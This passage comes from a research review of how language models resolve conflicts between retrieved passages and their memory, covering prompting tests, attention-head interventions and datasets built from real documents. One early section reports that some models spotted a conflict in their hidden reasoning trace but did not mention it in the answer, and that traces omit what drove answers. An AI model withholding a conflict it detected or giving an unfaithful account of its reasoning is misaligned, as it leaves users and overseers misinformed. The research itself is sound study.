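The test also included no request to report disagreements, and a short justification leaves little room for them. The one-third figure is therefore an estimate of how often these models report disagreements unprompted, and an explicit request might produce many more warnings.

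#### Conflicts that appear only in the reasoning trace

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a reasoning trace that chat programs often hide. Luo and colleagues had the same judge look for the conflict in these traces. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro identified it substantially more often in the trace than in the justification, which means they sometimes identified the conflict but didn't report it to the user.

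Silent adoption therefore doesn't always mean the model missed the conflict. Luo and colleagues describe it as a failure to register the conflict at all, but they used only the justification to distinguish silent from flagged adoption. Some of the silent cases probably had a warning in the trace.

Unlike the other three models, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged the conflict far more often in its justifications than in its traces. Traces therefore don't reliably show what influenced an answer. Luo and colleagues cite other research in which models' written reasoning omitted information that had affected their conclusions. If the other three models' traces were longer than their justifications, length may also explain part of their gap, because longer text has more room to mention a conflict.

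### Refusing, or complying with a correction

The same five models behaved differently when users asked for help with a document, such as adding its contents to a hospital protocol. Claude Sonnet 5 tended to refuse when the document was false. GPT-5.4 usually produced the requested text but corrected the false claim more often than any other model. When Claude Sonnet 5 did comply, it was less likely to flag the conflict.

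A correction is more useful than a refusal to someone who needs the protocol today, provided that it is right and easy to see. Refusing avoids producing a document that someone might paste into a protocol unread, but it leaves the user without help unless the model suggests what to do next. The researchers counted a response as a correction only if it explicitly said that the central claim needed replacing and offered a better account, so silently changing the recommended treatment would not have qualified.

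Refusals and corrections are harder to tell apart in practice. Luo and colleagues reviewed 74 refusals, of which only nine contained no output at all. Some of the rest offered one or more alternatives, such as drafting a corrected version, while others corrected the main error and drafted a revised text in the same reply. A user might well consider that last kind helpful, so the contrast between the two models depends partly on how the judge distinguished refusals from corrections.

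#### Higher stakes brought few extra warnings

Each request came in a low-stakes and a high-stakes version. With the same document on chest wounds, the low-stakes user wanted to expand personal study notes, and the high-stakes user wanted to update an emergency department's protocol.

Only Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 complied less often when the stakes were high. All five models flagged conflicts at similar rates in the high-stakes and low-stakes versions. Even in the high-stakes version, where a warning would have been most valuable, they usually failed to flag the most plausible documents. Similar rates would be fine if both were high, since warning someone about an error in study notes has little downside.

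The judging model, Claude Opus 4.8, may have affected these comparisons. It comes from the same developer as Claude Sonnet 5, and model judges can mark text differently when it conflicts with what they learned in training. Human ratings of a sample from each model would show whether the judge favoured one style of response.

### Making a model state both answers

A prompt can require a model to look for a conflict. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a five-step prompt in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* The model states the answer that the retrieved text implies, states its own prior answer, compares the two, identifies the claim behind any disagreement, and decides on a final answer.

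In a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,250 questions with altered passages, an ordinary retrieval prompt produced 63.0% correct answers and a five-step prompt produced 78.1%. A simple instruction to override the passage when it contradicted established facts reached 73.5%, so much of the improvement didn't require all five steps. The five-step prompt was clearly better than that instruction on swapped names and logical contradictions, but not on changed dates or distracting evidence.

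The model answers the second step with the document already in view, so its answer may not reflect its memory alone. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't the same as an answer given without context. In the instruction experiments, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 often repeated a visible false claim even when told to use their own knowledge. If the document has already changed the "prior" answer in this way, the comparison will show no conflict. Asking the question separately, without the document, avoids this problem.

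The improvement can't come only from the model returning to its memory. Without any passage, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 44.7% of the questions correctly, far fewer than it did with an altered passage under either prompt. The altered passages must still have contained useful information, perhaps including clues to the original answer. For many of the questions, the model may also not have remembered a correct answer for the passage to contradict.

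The three Claude models improved by 2.2 to 4.6 points with the five-step prompt. The researchers then inserted mistakes into the written steps, or cut them short, to see whether the final answer changed. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash was highly sensitive to these changes. The Claude models may have relied less on the written comparison to reach their answers, so a clear account of a conflict isn't proof that the model resolved it that way.

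### Inability or default?

Gemini 2.5 Flash provides the clearest evidence that a model can follow a passage by default. In the prior-commitment experiment, it nearly always accepted the false sentence, even after giving its own answer, but rarely did so when told to use its own knowledge. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the model can resist a document but normally defers to it, which seems right for short false claims about facts the model knows. A test that doesn't tell the model which source to use therefore measures which one it prefers, and a low memorization ratio doesn't show that the model has lost access to its memory.

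The same explanation doesn't work as well for Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3, which were given the instruction and still followed many false claims. It also doesn't fit tasks that need both sources. The open models tested by Sun and colleagues were explicitly allowed to give two answers but almost never did, and GPT-5 did little better than chance when it had to reason from a premise that contradicted common knowledge. These failures look more like limits in the models' abilities, although clearer questions and newer models might change the result.

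Some models identified the conflict in their reasoning and then omitted it from their answer, so failing to report it is at least partly default behavior. A tester could measure how large a part this plays by repeating the multiple-choice test with an added sentence asking the model to mention any disagreement between the passage and its own knowledge. The matching true passages would serve as a control, because a model that reported a disagreement every time would be following the instruction without detecting anything.

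## What happens inside a model when passage and memory disagree?

A model's answer shows whether it followed the passage or its memory, but not whether the other answer was still available inside the model. Researchers can look for that other answer in open models, because they can record and change the numbers these models compute while processing a prompt.

A language model represents each token of the prompt as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads and feed-forward blocks add their output to the vectors. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for "is" in "The capital of Poland is" can include information about Poland. Feed-forward blocks then process each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities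 for the next token.

Researchers often say that a model stores facts in its feed-forward blocks, but this is disputed. Augenstein reports that her group could remove most of the neurons in the feed-forward layers they examined without changing the model's predictions much. She suggests that attention may also encode knowledge.

A part of a model may be active whenever the model answers from memory and still have no influence on the answer. Researchers test for influence with a causal intervention. They change one internal value, leave the input and the rest of the model alone, and see whether the answer's probability changes.

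### Tracing answers to Fakepedia questions

Monea and colleagues applied this idea to GPT2-XL and Llama2-7B, using the generated paragraphs of Fakepedia as context. They ran each question in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model answers normally, and the researchers record its internal values and the probability of its answer.
2. In the corrupted run, they replace the tokens that name the subject, such as "iOS 8", with a special token that has no meaning. This usually makes the original answer less probable.
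3. In the restored run, they keep the corrupted prompt but put back the recorded values for one token, in all layers at once.

The effect of that token is the share of the lost probability that the restoration recovers:

effect = (restored probability − corrupted probability) / (clean probability − corrupted probability)

If the answer's probability falls from 0.8 in the clean run to 0.2 in the corrupted run, and rises to 0.5 in the restored run, the effect is 0.3/0.6, or 50%. The researchers measured attention and feed-forward blocks separately. Restoring all layers together made the analysis 48 times faster for GPT2-XL than restoring one layer at a time, but researchers can't use it to tell which layer matters.

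The feed-forward blocks at the last token of the subject had a large effect when the models did not give the passage's answer, but no single part stood out when they did. Monea and colleagues conclude that recall from memory has a fairly definite location, while the use of a passage is spread across the model.

The second half of that conclusion is less secure. The method restores all the attention heads at a token together, so it could not have singled out one influential head. The researchers also count any answer other than the passage's as a failure to use the passage, so some of the "memory" cases may be wrong answers that came from neither the passage nor memory.

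The researchers trained a classifier to predict an answer's source from 18 measurements of how much each part of the model mattered at each position. They used 4,000 GPT2-XL answers, half of them from the passage. The classifier was right on 92.8% of the answers held back for testing, compared with 76.3% for one that had only the probabilities from the clean and corrupted runs. The test answers came from the same model and dataset as the training answers, and Monea and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy may not hold elsewhere. The method also needs many runs per question, which makes it impractical for checking answers as users receive them.

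### Memory heads and context heads

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, studied individual attention heads by giving models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Because the model adds each head's output to the token's vector, they could calculate how much each head raised the score of "Warsaw" relative to "London". They called a head that favoured the remembered city a memory head, and one that favoured the city in the prompt an in-context head.

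The researchers multiplied the value vectors of one memory head in Pythia-1.4B, which has 384 heads, by −0.7, reversing what the head contributes. Context answers rose from 26% to 86.2%, and memory answers fell from 43% to 4%. Replies that matched neither city also fell, from 31% to about 10%, so the drop in memory answers accounts for about two-thirds of the gain in context answers.

Getting the model to rely more on memory was harder. Strengthening the same head raised the share of memory answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that adjusting attention may not be enough if feed-forward blocks store the facts.

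The head was also specialised, mainly promoting words related to geography. On CounterFact, a dataset that also covers products, names and dates, the same adjustment reduced both memory answers and context answers and produced more invalid ones. The head therefore seems to help recall places, and there is little sign that it controls how much the model relies on memory in general.

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) turned these observations into a three-stage account based on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In the early layers, feed-forward blocks add information about the words in the prompt. Attention then carries the content of the question to the last token. In the later layers, memory heads use the country's name to retrieve the true capital, while context heads copy the false one from the prompt, and the conflict arises where their outputs are combined.

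The evidence for the last stage comes from blocking attention between particular tokens. When GPT-2 XL answered from memory, blocking its attention to the false capital made the memory answer more probable, while blocking its attention to the country's name in the same false sentence made it less probable. A sentence that contradicts a fact can thus help the model recall that fact by naming its subject. Leftover details in an edited passage, such as the Washington Monument in a text about London, might work the same way, but none of these studies tested that.

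When the researchers added a sentence stating the true capital, GPT-2 XL chose that capital 97.6% of the time, but the blocking tests indicated that it was now copying the name from the added sentence. When a test includes evidence for both answers, a "memory answer" may therefore involve little recall.

To find the heads, Jin and colleagues replaced the false capital with a placeholder and recorded each head's output. They then ran the original prompt again, replacing one head's output with the recorded one, and measured how much the balance between the two answers shifted. They removed the heads that worked against the desired answer by setting their outputs to zero. Across eight models, removing the heads that worked against memory answers raised the average share of those answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing the heads that worked against context answers raised their share from 50.3%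 to 88.8%. The researchers did not test what else the models lost, and they warn that the removed heads may have other functions.

### The same head can have opposite effects

Li and colleagues challenged the idea that an attention head promotes only the passage's answer or only the remembered one. Using Gemma-2B and the capitals in ParaConflict, they identified the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false capital after a single false sentence. They then removed the same heads when the context was a coherent paragraph. The table shows how each removal changed the probability of the two answers, in percentage points.

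| Head (layer, number) | False answer, one sentence | False answer, paragraph | True answer, one sentence | True answer, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,0 | +18 | +4 | −3 | −3 |
| 15,6 | +16 | +8 | −4 | −4 |
| 9,3 | +13 | −17 | −8 | +9 |
| 13,5 | +11 | −13 | −3 | +7 |

Two of the four reversed. After one sentence, heads 9,3 and 13,5 supported the true answer, and after a paragraph they supported the false one. (Li and colleagues call all four "context heads", but under the earlier definition they would be memory heads, since removing them favours the context answer.)

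*Memory vs. Context?* describes this as heads switching roles when the conflict changes slightly, but the change is larger than that. The paragraph is much longer than the single-sentence prompt and, unlike it, ends in a question-and-answer format. Either difference could have altered what the heads received from earlier layers.

Li and colleagues also removed whole layers and parts of layers. Nearly every removal made the true answer less probable when there was no conflict and more probable after a false paragraph. But after a false paragraph, the true answer's probability started at about 0.03, so it could hardly fall. The reversals of individual heads are better evidence, because the probability of the false answer moved substantially in both directions.

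Removing more harmful heads at once could also help less. After a false paragraph, removing the most harmful head raised the true answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the three most harmful raised it to 0.24, but removing the ten most harmful raised it to only 0.14. Each removal changes the input to later layers, so a head that was harmful before may be useful afterwards.

#### How one head could do both jobs

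Li and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation, using a model with two layers and one head in each. The model has to learn two tasks: recalling the fact that goes with a subject, and repeating the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. The second head can do both. It attends to the word it could repeat with strength C₁ and outputs that word with strength C₃. It attends to the subject with strength C₂ and outputs the stored fact with strength C₄. If a prompt invites both responses, the model gives the memory answer when

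exp(C₁) × C₃ < exp(C₂) × C₄

and otherwise gives the context answer. The exponentials come from the formula that converts attention scores into weights. The researchers also prove that ordinary training can produce such a head, though only in an even simpler model.

This example shows why removing heads can fail. The second head depends on the first to locate the word it should repeat. Without the first head, the second can only recall the fact, so removing both eliminates the memory answer that the intervention was meant to restore.

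### Running the model twice

Li and colleagues designed an intervention, Just Run Twice (JuICE), to avoid both problems. They test each head on four examples that cover the different kinds of conflict, and keep only heads that help, or at least do no harm, in every kind. They then run the model once without changes and save the outputs of the five or ten best heads. In a second run, they add scaled copies of these outputs, with a positive or negative sign, to the same heads. Because the saved outputs come from the unmodified first run, changing one head does not distort the correction applied to the next.

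The table compares JuICE with Jin and colleagues' method of removing attention heads. It shows the share of true answers, averaged over the six kinds of fact in ParaConflict.

| Model | Removal, one false sentence | Removal, false paragraph | JuICE, one false sentence | JuICE, false paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 41.1% | 42.4% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama2-7B | 82.0% | 54.5% | 82.5% | 83.0% |
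| Llama3-8B | 78.1% | 39.2% | 84.2% | 84.7% |

For the two larger models, the methods differ little after a single sentence but a lot after a paragraph. JuICE's second run contributes to the larger difference. A version of JuICE that makes its changes in a single run reached between 52.7% and 73.7% after a paragraph.

The false paragraph does not contain the true answer, so the models must have supplied it from memory once the researchers adjusted a few attention heads. The false text had evidently overridden the memory, but the memory could still be recovered. Recovery was less complete in Phi-2, another small model, which reached 50.2%.

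JuICE can also make a model favour the passage, using attention heads chosen for that purpose. On the edited passages of NQ-Swap, it raised the share of answers that matched the passage from 38.7% to 58.4% in Gemma-2B and from 18.5% to 35.3% in Llama3-8B. Even with JuICE, Llama3-8B failed to give the passage's answer about two-thirds of the time.

### Where the two answers separate

The interventions point to the later layers, and so does a different method, the logit lens. *Memory vs. Context?* used it to convert the final token's vector after each layer into probabilities, as if that layer were the last, and compared the probabilities for the first token of the true capital and the first token of the false one. In all the model families tested, including Qwen3 and Ministral-3, the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network.

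The earlier layers may still contribute by holding the information that determines the outcome in a form that the final conversion cannot decode. The logit lens shows when a preference becomes readable, but finding its cause requires an intervention.

A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal values, can detect information that the logit lens misses, but an ordinary probe can't look for a name chosen after training. *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* (2025) solves this by marking the name with special tokens and training a small addition to the model to process them. The results suggest that knowledge from the context and knowledge from memory move between tokens through separate sets of attention heads. Conflicting knowledge persists across layers, while knowledge that matches in both sources accumulates and influences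 the output more.

The existence of separate sets of heads could be compatible with the reversals in Gemma-2B, because the two studies measured different things. A head could always carry information from the passage and still help or hinder the passage's answer depending on what other heads contribute.

*Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* reports that a probe on a model's intermediate values could accurately detect whether context and memory disagreed. A model may therefore contain a usable signal of the conflict even when it adopts a false passage without comment, but a probe can't show that the model uses that signal.

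### Do edited and generated passages engage the same mechanism?

No study described here traces the same facts through both an edited passage and a generated one. Yu and colleagues used single false sentences, while Monea and colleagues used generated paragraphs. Li and colleagues compared sentences with paragraphs, but they made the paragraphs by filling names into a template that GPT-4o wrote for each kind of fact. These paragraphs are therefore less varied than individually generated ones would be. For example, every false capital is described as "known for its vibrant culture and historical landmarks".

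The results for capitals suggest considerable overlap between the heads that matter for sentences and those that matter for paragraphs. Jin and colleagues found their heads with single sentences, then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the sentences as documents. Removing the heads still raised GPT-2 XL's share of memory answers on the documents from 47.2% to 93.3%. In Li and colleagues' tests, the older removal method also brought back the true capital after a false paragraph at least 88% of the time in all three models in the table above. It did much worse when both the form of the text and the kind of fact changed, reaching only 9.4% in Llama3-8B with paragraphs about company headquarters. The low averages for head removal therefore reflect poor transfer to other kinds of fact as much as a difference between sentences and paragraphs.

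Replacing a false sentence with a generated document can make a model either more or less likely to give the true answer. Before any intervention, Llama2-7B gave the true capital 46.3% of the time after a false sentence from Jin and colleagues and 95.5% of the time after one of their documents. With Li and colleagues' material, the rate fell from 22.3% after a sentence to zero after a paragraph. The texts and question formats differed, and either difference could explain the opposite results. A mechanism found with one set of generated passages may not explain how a model responds to another.

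A direct test could use the three landmark versions of the passage about London and a generated passage of the same length. If removing the same attention heads changed the answer by a similar amount for each passage, that would be good evidence of a shared mechanism. If only the Washington Monument version depended on attention to the landmark, that would mean the leftover detail was causing the model to recall the memorized answer.

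### From small open models to frontier systems

The models in these intervention studies have at most 13 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier. Most are base models, and the researchers tested them on short factual questions where the answer is the next thing the model writes. Such experiments can show, for example, that a model can retain a fact it doesn't state, or that a few attention heads can change whether it answers from the passage or from memory, but they can't show that a frontier system has corresponding heads or that adjusting them would have the same effect.

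The late separation of answers may hold more widely, since it appeared in several families and in models of up to 32 billion parameters. The role of particular heads is less likely to generalize, because it changed with the kind of fact and the form of the text even within one small model. Augenstein also reports that her group compared techniques for changing how models use context, from simple prompts to interventions on internal parts, and found that none was clearly the best.

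Reasoning models add another difficulty because they can write out both answers, compare them, and use that comparison when they reply. The conflict may then extend over hundreds of tokens, whereas the experiments above examine the step that produces a single token. Applying these experiments to reasoning models would require interventions at many points in the trace, and for closed models only the developers have the access to make them.

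## Do findings from invented passages hold for real documents?

The invented passage about Néma repeats its claim in almost every sentence, but real documents are rarely so direct. When researchers searched for evidence on whether Sapodilla Cay belongs to Guatemala, one result described a court case between Belize and Honduras over the islands, which Guatemala also claims. The text is relevant but doesn't settle who owns the islands. If models treat such text differently from invented passages, tests with invented passages may poorly predict how models use real search results.

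The Sapodilla text comes from DRUID, a dataset that Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues built to examine this problem (*A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2024). They took 1,329 claims, mostly from fact-checking websites, and searched for each on Google and Bing. A ranking program then picked the most relevant parts of the pages. This produced 5,490 claim-text pairs, and human annotators judged whether each text supported the claim, refuted it or left it open.

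### How retrieved text differs from invented text

The table compares DRUID with two datasets of invented text. ConflictQA comes from Xie and colleagues, and CounterFact consists of single sentences. The last row combines the paper's separate counts for supporting and refuting texts.

| | CounterFact | ConflictQA | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts that leave the claim open | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Average length in characters | 45 | 570 | 745 |
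| Share of the claim's words found in the text | 93% | 76% | 66% |
| Texts with a hedging word | 0.06% | 15% | 37% |
| Texts that refer to an outside source | 0% | 27% | 41% |
| Texts that contradict Llama 3.1 8B's own verdict | 50% | 50% | 12% |

Some of these differences come from how the researchers built the datasets. They removed sentences from DRUID that nearly repeated the claim, which lowers the overlap in wording. They also assumed that every invented text settles its claim, but one ConflictQA passage does not. It is meant to refute the claim that Canada's women's field hockey team plays field hockey, yet it says only that the team plays football "as well".

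Conflict with memory was much rarer in the retrieved texts (12%). Both invented datasets pair each claim with one text for it and one against it, so half of their texts contradict the model by design. The paper's 58% figure for DRUID covers only the supporting texts. Even some of the 12% may not be conflicts with memory. Before seeing any evidence, Llama called the claim false for 80% of the texts that settled it, so some of its verdicts may reflect a tendency to answer "False" rather than memory.

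### How two models used the evidence

Hagström and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B to answer "True", "False" or "None", first without a text and then with one. For each answer, they measured how far its probability moved as a share of how far it could have moved:

- if the probability rises, change = (new − old) / (1 − old)
- if it falls, change = (new − old) / old

The score measures each change in probability as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction. It adds the changes that agree with the text and subtracts those that go against it, so it runs from −3 to 3. One claim places the Danish Outdoor Council in Perth, but the text places it in Copenhagen. After reading the text, Llama raised the probability of "False" from 0.69 to 0.84, which is 0.48 of the possible increase. It lowered "None" from 0.17 to 0.15 and "True" from 0.14 to 0.01, which are 0.12 and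 0.93 of the possible decreases. All three changes agree with the text, so they add up to a score of about 1.5.

| | CounterFact | ConflictQA | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, supporting text | 1.10 | 1.65 | 0.39 |
| Llama, refuting text | 0.40 | −0.22 | 1.28 |
| Pythia, supporting text | 0.19 | 1.75 | 0.74 |
| Pythia, refuting text | −0.30 | −0.66 | 0.03 |

The researchers conclude that datasets of invented passages exaggerate both how well models use supporting text and how often they move away from what a refuting text says. The second conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the refuting texts in the two datasets differ in how often they agreed with the model. In DRUID, Llama had already called the claim false for 92% of the refuting texts, so those texts mostly agreed with it. In ConflictQA, refuting texts contradicted Llama 71% of the time. The scores of 1.28 and −0.22 therefore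 largely compare texts that agreed with Llama to texts that contradicted it.

The supporting texts in DRUID are a better test of whether real evidence can change a model's first verdict. With these texts, Llama's "False" answers fell from 58% to 14%, but its "True" answers rose only from 41% to 55%. Most of the rest became "None", although the annotators had judged the texts sufficient. Similarly, with ConflictQA's refuting texts, "True" answers fell from 71% to 35% and about half of all answers became "None". In both cases, the text often moved the model off its first verdict but not to the opposite one.

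The wording of the prompt complicates all of these results. When the researchers gave Llama no text, they asked whether the claim was true. When they gave it a text, they asked whether the text supported or refuted the claim, which a model should answer without using its memory. The prompt also determined which dataset had the highest average score. With a prompt they had tuned on DRUID examples, Llama averaged 0.84 on DRUID, 0.74 on CounterFact and 0.71 on ConflictQA. With a plain prompt, it averaged 0.34 on DRUID, 0.57 on CounterFact and 0.56 on ConflictQA.

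#### Properties that mattered only in invented text

In ConflictQA, Llama used a supporting text more when the text contained more of the claim's words. In DRUID, this overlap was only weakly related to how much Llama used the text. Someone who studied only ConflictQA might therefore overestimate how much similar wording matters.

No single property predicted much in DRUID. The source was somewhat more informative, as both models followed refuting texts from fact-checking sites more closely than other refuting texts. Hagström and colleagues suggest this is because these sites address the claim directly, in assertive language and with several arguments. If so, fact-checks share some of the features that make generated passages effective. Some results held in both ConflictQA and DRUID. References to outside sources made little difference, and Llama made less use of long refuting texts. These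 are correlations from two small models, and they don't show which property caused the difference.

### When the document is right and the model is wrong

In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) tested memory more directly. They asked each model questions from six standard datasets without context and kept the ones it answered wrongly. This left between 766 and 7,007 questions, depending on the model and dataset. They asked these again with the real passage that contained the correct answer. In their example, the model answers that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, but the disease in the passage is cholera.

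| Model | Kept its wrong answer | Gave the correct answer | Gave another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 1.6% | 77.0% | 21.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2.2% | 77.4% | 20.6% |

These averages correspond to memorization ratios of about 2% and 3%. Llama2-7B had a ratio of 2.6% when Xie and colleagues gave it two generated passages supporting the same answer. For that model at least, using generated text doesn't seem to have greatly exaggerated how often passages override its remembered answer.

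Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models ignoring retrieved documents is "not a significant practical problem", but their design made models more likely to follow the document. The models' remembered answers were wrong, and wrong answers are often guesses, while Wu and colleagues found that models give up uncertain answers more easily. The researchers also chose their instructions for high accuracy, and these mostly told models to extract the answer directly from the context. Finally, each model received a single passage that always contained the correct answer, which no search system can guarantee.

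The scoring method also affects the results. When the researchers accepted only exact matches and skipped their filters, the share of retained answers for one model with 7 billion parameters ranged from 2.1% to 9.2% across the datasets. With the full procedure, neither model of that size exceeded 3.4% on any dataset. The difference came largely from correct answers that were worded differently from the dataset's and did not need to change. Similar errors inflate the "another answer" column. Of 100 such answers that the researchers read, 42 were in the wrong format, 10 were also correct, and in 13 cases the dataset's own answer was wrong.

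#### A wrong answer that also appears in the document

Real passages often mention several plausible names. One passage describes the Super Bowl 50 halftime show, which Coldplay headlined with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. A model asked to name the main performer answered "Beyoncé" from memory, and gave the same answer after reading the passage.

Kortukov and colleagues found that Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer 4 to 11 percentage points more often when the passage happened to contain that answer, an effect they call "parametric bias". To test whether the answer's presence alone was responsible, they added the model's wrong answer after the passage, under the label "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, the share of wrong answers kept rose from 1.4% to 12.5% for Llama2-7B and from 1.7% to 8.4% for Mixtral-8x7B.

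Some of this increase may come from copying. If a random wrong name under the same label produced as many errors, the model's memory would explain little of it. But removing the remembered name from passages that already contained it reduced retention slightly, by up to 1.8 points for Mixtral-8x7B, so the name seems to have some influence.

Entity substitution can't reveal this effect because it removes the remembered answer from the passage, and generated passages usually leave it out too. Both methods may therefore overstate how readily a model would follow a real article over its memory, since an article on a new pope, for example, will probably mention the previous one.

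### When real documents disagree with one another

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, measured how often a search returns conflicting answers. They collected up to ten Google results for each of 1,510 questions that earlier annotators had judged unambiguous. For about 25% of the questions, the results supported different answers. For example, results for the release date of Kendrick Lamar's first album pointed to 2003, 2011 and the end of the 2010s.

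Liu and colleagues counted any difference in answers as a conflict, even if the texts could both be true. Only one person labelled each question, and when one of the researchers checked 50 examples, agreement on whether there was a conflict was moderate (a kappa of 0.615). DRUID has a somewhat higher rate of conflict, with evidence on both sides for 451 of its 1,329 claims, but those claims come from fact-checkers, who choose claims that people dispute.

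When the results conflicted, annotators most often chose the answer with the most support, much as models tended to give the answer that most of the invented passages supported. This rule often doesn't settle the question, because at least half of the results supported the same answer in only 29% of the conflicting cases. Liu and colleagues report that conflicting results substantially reduced the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Phi-3.

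Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) built *WikiContradict* from contradictions that Wikipedia's editors had marked. They checked 261 of the editors' tags, found only 130 valid, and wrote 253 questions, each with two contradictory passages. The passages in one pair differ on whether two or three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse. In 36% of cases, the contradiction takes some reasoning to find. For instance, one passage gives the number of survivors of the *Lusitania*, while the other gives only the numbers aboard and killed.

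The researchers read five models' answers to 48 of the questions. An answer counted as correct only if it gave both versions without preferring one. With an ordinary instruction, 2.1% to 10.4% of each model's answers were correct. An instruction to consider contradictory information raised Llama-3-70B's rate from 10.4% to 43.8%, but GPT-4's only from 6.3% to 10.4%. Most of Llama's gain came from obvious contradictions.

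This agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that open models almost never gave both answers when a task called for both. It also shows that asking a model to look for conflicts can lead it to report ones that don't exist. When asked directly, GPT-4 identified the contradiction in about 88% of the pairs. But when the researchers rewrote the passages to agree, it recognized the agreement only 44% of the time and otherwise reported a conflict.

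Hou and colleagues report that swapping the two passages made little difference. In tests with invented passages, however, order strongly affected some models. These results are compatible because a model that always repeated the last passage would change its answer after the swap but earn only partial credit either way, so their score can't detect the preference.

#### Namesakes, changes and disputes

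*Who's Who* (2024) introduces WhoQA, a dataset that uses ambiguous questions and easily confused entities, such as namesakes, to create conflicts without invented text. Most models did better after seeing examples that alerted them to possible conflicts. Two Llama 3 models gained little because they already tried to list every answer. Questions with more conflicting answers were harder.

*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) collected facts that change over time and facts that depend on the viewpoint to study whether inconsistency within a model's memory affects how readily it accepts a passage. One of its measures, semantic entropy, captures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. According to Hagström and colleagues, several of whom also worked on this dataset, models had the most trouble using context for changing facts,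 which are also the facts for which people most need retrieval.

### False advice in real clinical notes

An experimenter can also put one invented claim into an otherwise real document. Omar, Sorin and colleagues did this in a January 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center, they gave 20 models 3.4 million prompts containing false medical information. *Don't Believe Everything Medical AI Tells You* (American Association for Respiratory Care, 2026) lists the materials: real hospital discharge summaries with a fabricated recommendation, common health myths from Reddit, and 300 short scenarios written by physicians.

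Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted false information more often from the discharge notes than from social media. This fits the evidence that a false claim is more likely to mislead models when it names an official source. But the two kinds of document also contained different claims. Models have probably seen common Reddit myths in training, often with corrections, while a recommendation fabricated for a discharge note is new to them. Luo and colleagues put the same claims into different formats and found little sign that formal documents were more convincing.

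The models had to detect misinformation and identify faulty reasoning. Neither task tests what a model would have answered without the text. A model that accepted a false recommendation might have answered correctly without it or might have been wrong anyway, so the results measure susceptibility to false advice, not reliance on context over memory.

### What each design gives up

The studies also differ in what has to disagree with what:

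| Study | Text | Where the conflict lies |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Generated passages | Between the passage and the model's own answer |
| Kortukov and colleagues | Real passages | Between the passage and the model's wrong answer |
| Hagström and colleagues | Web pages | Between the text and the model's verdict, in a minority of cases |
| Hou and colleagues | Wikipedia passages, lightly edited | Between two passages |
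| Liu and colleagues | Google results | Between two or more results |
| Omar and colleagues | Includes real notes with an invented recommendation | Between the text and medical fact |

An experimenter who invents passages can choose a fact the model knows well, contradict it, and keep the wording constant, while one who uses real documents has to accept whatever conflicts exist. When a trustworthy document contradicts a model, the model is usually wrong, so Kortukov and colleagues couldn't test how a model treats a false document that contradicts a correct memory. Their experiments therefore measured something different from experiments with false generated passages, even though the ratios are similar.

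In tests with both invented passages and real documents, models usually abandon a wrong or weak memory when a single passage clearly answers the question, and they seldom report both sides unprompted. The results differ more on why models use some texts and not others. The effect of similar wording found in ConflictQA almost disappeared in DRUID.

Explanations of what happens inside models may not transfer well to real documents either. *Where Knowledge Collides* tested interventions on four models, and the interventions were markedly less effective on real conflicts than on synthetic ones. Attention heads that specialised in one of the competing facts were far more common in the synthetic cases. The study concerns conflicts within a model's memory, so it is only indirect evidence about conflicts between memory and a passage.

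Most of the results on real documents also come from older models. Hagström, Kortukov, Hou, Liu and their colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024. Luo and colleagues and Jeripity Venkata tested much newer models, but with invented text. Karpathy's exchange with Gemini 3 involved real articles and a newer model, but it is only an anecdote.

News published after a model's training ended would allow a better test. A tester could give the model a real article about a new officeholder, a copy with only the name made false, and two generated articles, one with each name. Comparing the real article with the altered copy would show whether the model can tell a true update from a false one. Comparing the real article with the generated one that gives the same name would show how much more often the model accepts the name from generated text.
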